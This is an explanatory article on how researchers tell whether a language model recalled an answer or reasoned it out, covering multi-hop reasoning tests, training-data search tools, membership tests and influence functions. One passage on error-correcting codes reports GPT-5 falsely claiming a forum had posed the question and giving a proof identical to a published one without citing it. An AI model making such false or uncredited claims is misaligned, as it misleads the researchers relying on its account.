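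Later experiments found the same ability in models' descriptions of themselves. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then report that its code was insecure, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that some models trained to choose risky options later called themselves risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats both the hidden values and these self-descriptions as induction, in which a model infers a pattern that many training examples share.

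These successes are uneven. When GPT-3.5 had to identify two unnamed functions that produced a mixed set of outputs, it beat the baseline but usually failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues designed their training data so that almost every example gave evidence about the hidden values, whereas ordinary web text mixes such clues with much unrelated material.

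### Two-hop and three-hop questions in 2026

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on questions that combine real facts arbitrarily. To answer one of them, a model has to recall the atomic number of rubidium, add it to 1900 and recall who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year.

Greenblatt relied on combinations of facts that nobody would have much reason to write about, instead of searching a collection of documents for the answers, as was done for SOCRATES. He chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

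Some of the tests added *filler tokens*, which in this case were the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. They say nothing about the answer, but a model performs some computation at every token, so they give it more opportunity to work on the question before it has to reply. These are some of the results:

| Model and setting | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
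| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the separate steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

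Hidden reasoning could have inflated the Gemini figures, because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. To limit this, he wrote the start of its reply and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He put the chance of significant inflation at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions count against it, since hidden reasoning should have raised them.

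Many of these questions go through a year or another number, and the models in the SOCRATES study did worst when the bridge entity was a year. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but Gemini 3 Pro's 46% without filler strongly suggests that at least some language models can join facts through a year.

Greenblatt's results also show the danger of relying on one example. In 2023, Leo Gao challenged future models to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, answered this correctly 80% of the time but scored 36% on a larger set of similar questions. Claude Opus 4.5 never got Gao's question right in 128 attempts but scored 7.3% on the larger set.

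Models with publicly available weights also improve with filler tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked 637 questions such as which letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. These scores are higher than most of Greenblatt's, but a single letter is much easier to guess than the name of a Nobel laureate.

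Small models still struggle to join two facts even when the prompt contains both. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters and gave them a very simple two-hop question. Three sentences in the prompt state people's birth years, three more say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the question asks for a birth year. Most of the models scored about the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest models of the standard design reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researcher added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

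Allen-Zhu tested these models before they were trained to answer questions, so the result does not apply to every model of that size. Llama 3 8B, which had been trained this way, could answer some of Balesni's questions when the facts were in the prompt.

### GPT-6 Astra

The largest change came with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (Subramani, 2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Subramani had suspected that contamination explained Astra's high scores when solving mathematics problems without written reasoning, so he made up many of the questions. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported that they used no reasoning tokens.

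One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person after whom a city's international airport is named. Each version describes the city less directly than the one before:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
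| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Every version has the same answer, so a model that recalled it for one version would not necessarily do worse with each added step. The steady decline fits a model that works through the chain and is more likely to fail as the chain gets longer. Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

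Each row repeats a single question, so 62% means that Astra was right in 31 of 50 attempts at that question, and it might do much better or worse on another question of the same length. Guessing could also produce some correct answers. If most surnames have between four and ten letters, a model that picked one of the seven matching elements at random would be right about 14% of the time, so the 20% in the last row is weak evidence. The 100% in the first row is much harder to explain by luck.

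Subramani acknowledges that Astra may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. Its final answers can't show whether it did, but researchers can look for the bridge entities in a model's internal activity. He suspects that Astra's ability comes from *looping*, in which a model passes its internal results through some of the same layers more than once. That would let it look up a fact after identifying a bridge entity, even if the facts are stored in the wrong order for a model without looping. He did not test this, and he notes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

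### Whether the earlier limits still hold

They no longer hold for the best models and familiar facts. GPT-4 rarely answered Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered about half of them and GPT-6 Astra can sometimes follow longer chains. Accuracy still falls as questions require more steps. A person who knew the facts would answer Subramani's most indirect questions in less than two minutes.

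Allen-Zhu's and Karmim's results show that the limits largely remain for small models. It is less clear whether they remain when a leading model has to join two newly taught facts. Greenblatt and Subramani used only real facts, which had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so neither repeated the experiment in which GPT-4o could not connect Russ with Showing.

An immediate correct answer to an obscure two-hop question therefore suggests that GPT-4 used a source or a shortcut, but the same answer from GPT-6 Astra is ambiguous. A tester can learn more about a model like Astra by comparing its accuracy on two sets of equally difficult questions. In the first set, each question's first and last items appear together in some document, and in the second they don't. If the model does much better on the first set, it is probably getting some of those answers from those documents.

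## Searching the training data for a source

The most direct way to check whether a model could have recalled an answer is to look for a document that states it. In the library example, an investigator would search the training data for a page saying that a book ten days late costs $1.40. There are four main kinds of search:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
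| Exact matching | A string, such as "ten days late" | Every place where the string occurs | Other wordings, such as "10 days overdue" |
| N-gram index | A string, or several at once | A count and the matching documents, usually within seconds | The same as exact matching |
| Output tracing | A model's whole response | The parts of the response that occur word for word in the training data, with the documents | Sources that the model put into its own words |
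| Search by meaning | A question, an answer or a passage | The passages closest in meaning | Sources that rank too low in the results |

### Searching for exact words

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so investigators build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens from four public text collections. Investigators can use it to look up *n-grams* (runs of *n* tokens) of any length.

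The index is a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that start there, so all the places where "ten days late" begins are next to one another. The program finds the first and last of them, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary, and gets the count from the distance between them. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Infini-gram can also retrieve documents that contain both "ten days late" and "$1.40", which is more useful here because each string alone appears on many unrelated pages.

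In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index to search 46 terabytes of text for questions from 24 well-known tests. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered set of web pages, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were contaminated.

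A document that contains a test question does not always contain the answer. Of the contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared together with the correct answer in the test's own format, and 10.9% appeared without it. In an unfiltered crawl of the web from January 2025, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. A few matches were false alarms, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in a page of unconnected sentences. The search also misses questions with small changes in wording or capitalisation.

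### Tracing a whole response

With an n-gram index, the investigator has to guess which words to look for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, automated this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. OLMoTrace takes a model's response and works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of words in the response that also occur in the training data. A run can't continue past a full stop.
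2. It keeps the runs with the rarest combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the response.

For the largest model, OLMo 2 32B, the search covers 4.6 trillion tokens. A response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

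In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its solution calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and OLMoTrace found that line word for word in the data from a later training stage. The same line could appear in the solutions to many problems, so the match does not show that the model had seen this problem. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

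OLMoTrace wouldn't help much with the library fine. A run can't continue past a full stop, so the program would probably split "$1.40" at the decimal point. If the model's whole response was "You owe $1.40", almost nothing distinctive would be left to match, even if the FAQ was in the training data.

Small edits also break up longer matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because each renamed variable split the snippet into short pieces that many other documents share.

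### Searching by meaning

A search by meaning can find a source that is worded differently from the query. One common approach converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This takes far more computing than an exact search, so investigators may search only a sample, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for most of Olmo 3's training data.

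Someone also has to read the results and decide whether any of them states the answer, because the search returns the closest passages even if none of them is a source. A page that gives the fine for 11 days is very close in meaning to the question about ten days, but a model could not recall $1.40 from it.

### When the training data is closed

Most developers do not publish their training data. In August 2025, Li and colleagues knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data was fully open and indexed for search. Pythia was too weak for their reasoning tests.

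For other models, investigators can search a *proxy corpus*, a public collection that probably resembles the training data, as SOCRATES's developers did to filter their two-hop questions. The result can depend heavily on the collection. When Xu and colleagues searched web crawls for a sample of questions from SQuAD, a reading test, they found that 2.7% were contaminated in the January 2025 crawl and 33% in the next. An investigator who searched only the January crawl could have concluded that SQuAD was almost uncontaminated.

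A web search can find pages that are missing from the proxy, but it covers the web as it is now. It may return a page posted after the model's training cut-off, or miss a page that was online before the cut-off and has since disappeared. Investigators should compare the date of any page they find with the cut-off.

A *membership test* uses the model itself to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. It typically checks whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. These tests are often unreliable. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that several of them barely beat random guessing in most settings.

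Suppose a test flags 60% of the texts that were in the training data and 40% of those that were not. An investigator runs it on 100 pages, ten of which were in the data. The test flags six of those ten and 36 of the other 90, so only six of the 42 flagged pages (14%) were in the training data.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure because doing so requires similar texts that the model has certainly not seen. Researchers have used pages published after the training cut-off, but a test may then detect differences between older and newer writing. Duan and colleagues found that such differences could explain some earlier successes.

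### Memorised text and likely text

A model may also give a text a high probability because the text is ordinary. Tiwari and colleagues designed their *prior-aware* metric of February 2026 to separate this from memorisation. It takes a passage from the training data and splits it into an opening *p* and an ending *s*. The passage counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

P(*s* | *p*) > *m*  and  P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*

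P(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model produces the ending after that ending's own opening. P(*s*) is the average probability of the same ending after other openings. The researchers estimated it from 5,000 random openings in the training data. For names of four tokens, they set *m* at 0.01, so a user would need about 100 attempts on average to get a name that only just qualified. They set *n* separately for each model, using endings that are easy to predict.

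A low ratio means the model produces the ending readily in many contexts. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scored 3.0, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scored 3,358. The researchers also tested passages that occurred only once in the training data, and about 40% of them had low ratios.

The metric takes much less compute than training models with and without each passage, and its scores agreed fairly well with that method's scores on 50 passages (a correlation of 0.71). But the cut-off *n* does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and the large-scale tests covered only models that had not gone through the later stages of training.

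A high score does not separate recall from inference either. A model that calculates the library fine and a model that has memorised the FAQ will both give "$1.40" a high probability after the question and a low one after unrelated text. The score can rule out only that the model tends to write "$1.40" whatever text comes before it.

### Tracing a chain of thought token by token

STIM, a method from Li and colleagues, measures how closely each token in a chain of thought follows patterns in the training data. At each point, it ranks the model's 20 most probable tokens by probability, and again by how often they occur with certain other words in the training data. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

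STIM calculates this score in three ways. The *local* score is based on how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it. The *long-range* score is based on how often the candidate occurs with important words from the question, and the *mid-range* score does the same with words from the model's earlier reasoning. In the fruit-counting error ("appearing 5 times"), the "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03.

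To study errors, the researchers used one model to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution and GPT-4o to pick out the wrong tokens in that step. The local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary school mathematics problems and 47% in the altered versions of these problems.

STIM assigns every wrong token to whichever score is highest, even if all three are low, so the 67% does not mean that memorisation caused two-thirds of the errors. A better guide is how often the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong, which was 31% of the time across all tasks, compared with 14% for a token picked at random. The scores therefore find wrong tokens better than chance does, but they usually pick a token that was not wrong.

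STIM gave correct steps higher scores than incorrect ones in the ordinary problems, but lower scores in the altered ones. Familiar patterns seem to help when they suit the problem and lead the model to make mistakes when they don't. These patterns come from counts over many documents, so STIM can't identify a single source.

The counts may also be approximate. Li and colleagues searched the Dolma 1.7 collection, which they describe as OLMo 2's training data, but OLMoTrace's developers list a different collection for the model's 32B version.

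### The Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems across his papers. Mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

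Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he did not know about. When he marks a problem as open, he means only that he has not seen a solution.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who ran the search, describe it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Sawhney first gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the web page for problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. He and Sellke then gave GPT-5 every problem marked as open and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found solutions to ten and significant partial results on ten others.

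Some of these sources would have been very hard to find by searching for exact words. The paper that solves problem 515 proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the main work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

GPT-5 also did some reasoning of its own. Problem 750 asked for a large group of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a paper showing that certain networks contain a large part whose points split into two groups, with no links inside either group. It then pointed out that the larger group gives a partial solution.

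Olson writes that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. But according to Sawhney and Sellke, they asked GPT-5 for references and it supplied them, so the misleading claim came from people describing the results. GPT-5 almost certainly used these papers, but it may have already known some of them from training and used the web only to confirm them.

### A proof that matched a published one

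A case in the same collection is harder to interpret. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. It first gave several faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of them had asked the question on an online forum. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced a correct and elegant proof of half the result, and they found the other half themselves.

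They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his, but GPT-5 had not mentioned him. In a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro gave the result and cited Alon's paper.

The account concludes that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without realising its source. The exact match makes this plausible, but the proof applies a classical theorem, so GPT-5 could also have found it independently. Its false starts fit either explanation, since a model could make them while working out a proof or while reconstructing one from incomplete memory. GPT-5 Pro's later citation doesn't show which explanation is right, because it came from a different model in a different conversation.

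### Separating new proofs from rediscoveries

In December 2025, a team led from Google DeepMind ran a mathematics system called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site still marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 63 of its answers were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem that Erdős had meant to pose. They sorted these 13 by where the solution came from:

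| Result | Problem numbers |
|---|---|
| First known solution | 652, 1051 |
| First known solution to part of the problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but people later found an earlier one in print | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Aletheia identified a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

For the three problems in the third row, the researchers checked Aletheia's written reasoning and found that it had not taken the solution directly from the published source. They acknowledge that it could have learned the solution in training, and they consider this very likely for problem 1089, which two mathematicians had solved in a remark in a 1981 paper. Aletheia never opens that paper in its reasoning, but it repeatedly mentions the sequel.

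The hardest part of the project was finding out whether solutions had already been published. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts found earlier ones. The team describes even five as an upper limit, and thinks it highly plausible that people found the remaining solutions years ago but did not think them important enough to publish.

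There is better evidence that problem 728 had no earlier solution. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes computer-checked proofs, solved it in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing. The November entry for problem 728 in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still describes it as a minor problem that was previously open.

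The mathematician Terence Tao notes that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. Feng and colleagues say the argument appears to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance. The model could therefore have learned the method from Pomerance's papers even if no document stated the answer.

### How much a failed search shows

Mathematicians now post failed searches on Bloom's site, and Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. Training cut-off dates can strengthen the case. Epoch AI (2026) tests models on a selection of Erdős problems, 17 of which now have solutions. Those solutions all appeared after June 2026, and as of 29 October 2026 no model it had tested had a published cut-off later than that June. The models therefore could not have recalled the solutions that Epoch AI lists, but they could have recalled an older one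 that everyone has overlooked, as most people had overlooked the comment that solved problem 1043.

An investigator can estimate how much a search misses by trying it on sources whose location is already known. For example, they could choose 50 pages in the training data that state a fine in varied wording, write a question about each, and have a colleague run the search without knowing which pages to look for. If the colleague finds 45 of the 50, a failed search for the $1.40 page is fairly good evidence that the training data contains no such page, but it shows very little if the colleague finds only 20.

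## Estimating which training documents influenced an answer

A search can show that a page stating the $1.40 fine was in the training data, but not whether the page affected the model's answer. The direct way to find out is to remove the page, train the model again and repeat the question. An *influence function* avoids retraining by using the finished model to estimate how its output would change if one training document had more weight in training, or none.

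If a model recalled $1.40 from the FAQ, the few pages that state this fine should have high influence scores. If it inferred the fine, the scores should be lower and spread over many pages that show the method, and those pages should have similar scores when the question asks about a different number of days.

### The formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average *loss* over the *N* training documents. The loss L of a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a lower loss means a more probable text. To study one document *d*, we add a small extra weight ε to its loss:

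θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/*N*) Σ L(*xᵢ*, θ) + ε L(*d*, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/*N* removes the document. The derivation finds how the best parameters begin to move as ε moves away from 0, and how that movement changes the loss of an answer *a*. The result is:

influence(*d*, *a*) = ∇L(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∇L(*a*), the gradient of the answer's loss | For each parameter, how fast the answer's loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly |
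| ∇L(*d*), the gradient of the document's loss | The same for the document |
| H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian | A correction for how easily each combination of parameters can move, given the rest of the training data |

Without the Hessian, the formula compares the two gradients. If they point the same way, a change that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A single document can shift the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but only slightly where it curves sharply, because there a small move makes the model worse on the other documents.

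A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less probable. Dividing the score by *N* gives the estimated increase in the answer's loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at a fine, and four training pages state $1.40, $1.40, $1.40 and $2.20. If the loss is half the squared error, the best guess is the average, $1.60, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient is 1.60 − 1.40 = 0.20 for the answer $1.40 and 1.60 − 2.20 = −0.60 for the $2.20 page. The influence is 0.20 × −0.60 = −0.12, so removing this page should lower the answer's loss by 0.12 ÷ 4 = 0.03. Retraining on the other three pages actually lowers it by 0.02. The estimate has the right sign but is too large, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the page's weight to its complete removal. The error is usually much smaller when each document is a tiny share of the data.

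A language model's Hessian is too large to store in full. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. One widely used method, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with the product of two much smaller matrices. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error.

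A better approximation can't fix some other problems. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. The effect of removing one document also varies with the randomness of training, and measuring it can miss the combined effect of a group of documents, such as thirty copies of the library's FAQ.

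### Facts and procedures in two models

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning. They studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, which were trained on the same data. Scoring all of that data for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they sampled 5 million 512-token passages from throughout training, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

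Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Twenty of the reasoning questions, the same for both models, asked for the slope of a line through two points. For example, the slope through (93, 28) and (74, 47) is (47 − 28) ÷ (74 − 93) = −1. The smaller model's other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger model's were equations such as 5*x* + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of problems that the models solved at least 80% of the time. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered the whole response.

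The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential passages for each question (the top 0.01%). They used keywords and a stronger language model to find candidates, then checked these by hand. For a reasoning question, they also counted an answer as found if its steps were in separate passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 passages | 7B model | 35B model |
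|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The paper reports two such answers for the smaller model's reasoning questions. Two out of 40 would be 5%, so the 7.4% may be based on a smaller total. The larger model's lower factual score may reflect harder questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

The low reasoning scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers found few complete answers anywhere in the sample. When they searched a random part of it, they found one more complete answer for the smaller model and none for the larger. The two passages that together contained that answer ranked about 900,000th and almost last.

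Single steps are more common and make a fairer comparison. For the smaller model, nine of the 43 passages that stated a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 that stated a factual answer. For the larger model, the counts were four of seven and 15 of 17. Passages that state an answer therefore seem to matter more for facts than for reasoning, but the difference is smaller than the first table suggests.

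### Documents that help with many questions

The better evidence for *procedural knowledge* comes from comparing passages' scores across questions. For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated all 5 million passages' scores on one question with their scores on the other. A high correlation means the same passages tended to help or hinder both answers.

For the smaller model, pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. To check whether this was only because slope questions look alike, the researchers wrote control questions that look similar but need no calculation. One was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the real slope questions.

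They also counted how many pairs within each task had a higher correlation than any question from that task had with a question that needed no reasoning:

| Task | Model | Pairs above this level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 |

The evidence is therefore strong for the slope questions but weak for the equation questions. The researchers conclude that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation between the equation questions.

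Layout also affects the slope results. Two slope answers with identical steps but different numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two others both gave a slope of −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Responses about two unrelated facts, the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both were short and put the answer in quotation marks.

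Passages that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, were often among the most influential for slope questions. They were in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's. The researchers found seven different passages with code and 13 with equations. One of the code passages was a JavaScript function containing the line `const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`, which works for any two points on a line that isn't vertical.

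Other passages show the same contrast. A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. A pest-control company's page, which explains that housefly larvae are maggots, ranked sixth for the question about larvae but was not in the top ten for any other question.

Code was also far more common among the most influential passages for reasoning than in the training data as a whole. But it was just as prominent among the passages that most reduced the probability of the responses, and was also over-represented for the control questions. This suggests that code matters for this kind of text, but not that it specifically teaches models to reason.

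### Objections to the conclusion

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned by combining procedures from many documents rather than by retrieving an answer. The most serious objection is that they searched only a sample of the training documents. The models might have relied more on rare documents that the sample missed than on the passages the researchers examined.

They consider this unlikely, because the top passages were clearly relevant, the slope questions shared influential passages, and the control questions mostly did not show the same pattern. They also think it implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. These are good reasons to think that general explanations contributed to the answers, but a document outside the sample could also have contributed.

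Another objection is that the researchers did not search the instructions and example responses used in both models' later training. They reply that, according to earlier studies, this training mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. But it can also teach a model how to lay out a solution, and layout affected the correlations. If the later data contained worked slope problems, the study would have missed their influence.

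For the larger model, the top passages accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. We might expect the opposite if a model reasons by drawing on many documents. The researchers suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual questions over more passages. They also say that noise may explain the result, since the top passage for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

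A larger share of the total influence doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. Suppose the total influence on a factual answer is 10 and the top passage contributes 2, while the total on a reasoning answer is 1 and the top passage contributes 0.3. The top passage's share is larger for reasoning (30% compared with 20%), but its influence is much smaller. This fits the study's finding that individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning, even after the researchers adjusted for how probable each response was.

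The scores may also reflect a document's influence on the explanation in an answer more than on the arithmetic. Most of a written solution to a slope problem is explanation, such as a sentence introducing the formula. A passage about slopes could make that sentence more probable without helping the model subtract 28 from 47. The researchers noticed that the specific numbers seemed to have little effect on the correlations. They suggest that the model's attention layers, which pass information between parts of a text, may handle the numbers. Their method scored only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

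The two models' scores for the same question also barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.02, although the models had trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one. Errors in the estimates could also produce such a low correlation, and the results don't show which explanation is correct.

### Checking the scores against a known source

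In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the text a model learned something from. They searched the training data for every sentence containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences they found. If only the first model answered correctly, the removed sentences had probably made the difference, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

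The models were versions of GPT-2 with 125 million or 356 million parameters, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared three influence scores. *GradSim* compares gradients and leaves out the Hessian, *TrackStar* approximates the Hessian with little compute, and K-FAC approximates it more accurately. They also tried *BM25*, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

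They took pairs of sentences from existing tests, one correct and one with an error, and ranked the training sentences by how much more they supported the correct one. These are the percentages of the top ten that contained the relevant pattern, for the model with the most training data:

| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
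| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

BM25 scored 100% on the last pattern, where a search for "himself" is enough. It scored about the same as K-FAC on question word order and lower than the best influence method on the other two patterns.

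Influence scores did worse on facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. When the model was trained on a general collection, 35% of TrackStar's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, compared with 26% when it was trained on Wikipedia. These results are still far better than chance, since a fact could have as few as ten such sentences among more than 5 million candidates.

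BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It subtracted one statement's keyword score from the other's, and when two statements differ only in the word "France" or "Germany", the result depends almost entirely on those words. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by their score for the correct statement alone.

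Many of the other highly ranked sentences were loosely relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for facts mentioned only one half of the fact. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" were also common. The researchers suspect that their adjustment for the size of the gradients gives a single name too much weight in very short texts.

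This evaluation supports the conclusion of Ruis and colleagues in one respect. The influence scores usually favoured relevant text, so the high ranking of explanations of slopes is informative. But the evaluation also weakens the argument from missing answers. Even for facts that a model got wrong without the relevant sentences, most of the top ten did not state the fact, so a document can matter to an answer without ranking near the top.

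The two studies are hard to compare directly. Ruis and colleagues asked whether the answer appeared anywhere in the top 500 passages, which is a much easier target than filling the top ten. They used the same method for facts and reasoning, so ordinary errors should have affected both. Their comparison of facts with reasoning would be misleading if the method missed sources more often for reasoning questions, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not test. The largest model Sindlinger and colleagues used was also about 20 times smaller than the smaller Command R model.

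### Why standard scores can miss the source

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B extra training on documents about fictional functions and sorting rules. Some documents taught that a function always returns a particular value, and others taught which queue an object with a certain property goes to. The test questions used new wording, and the sorting questions also described new objects. Because the rules were fictional, the researchers knew which documents had taught them.

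The researchers varied the number of documents that taught each rule and measured what share of those documents each method found. If 50 documents taught a rule, for example, they counted how many of them the method ranked in its top 50. For the functions, EK-FAC found 70% of the documents when each function had one, but 45% when each had 50. The share found by TRAK, another influence method, fell from about 90% to less than 10%. For the sorting rules, no influence method found more than 32% of the documents, although the models had learned the rules from them.

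BM25 did well throughout because the invented names and properties made the sources easy to find by keyword. Its advantage would be smaller if many unrelated documents used the same words.

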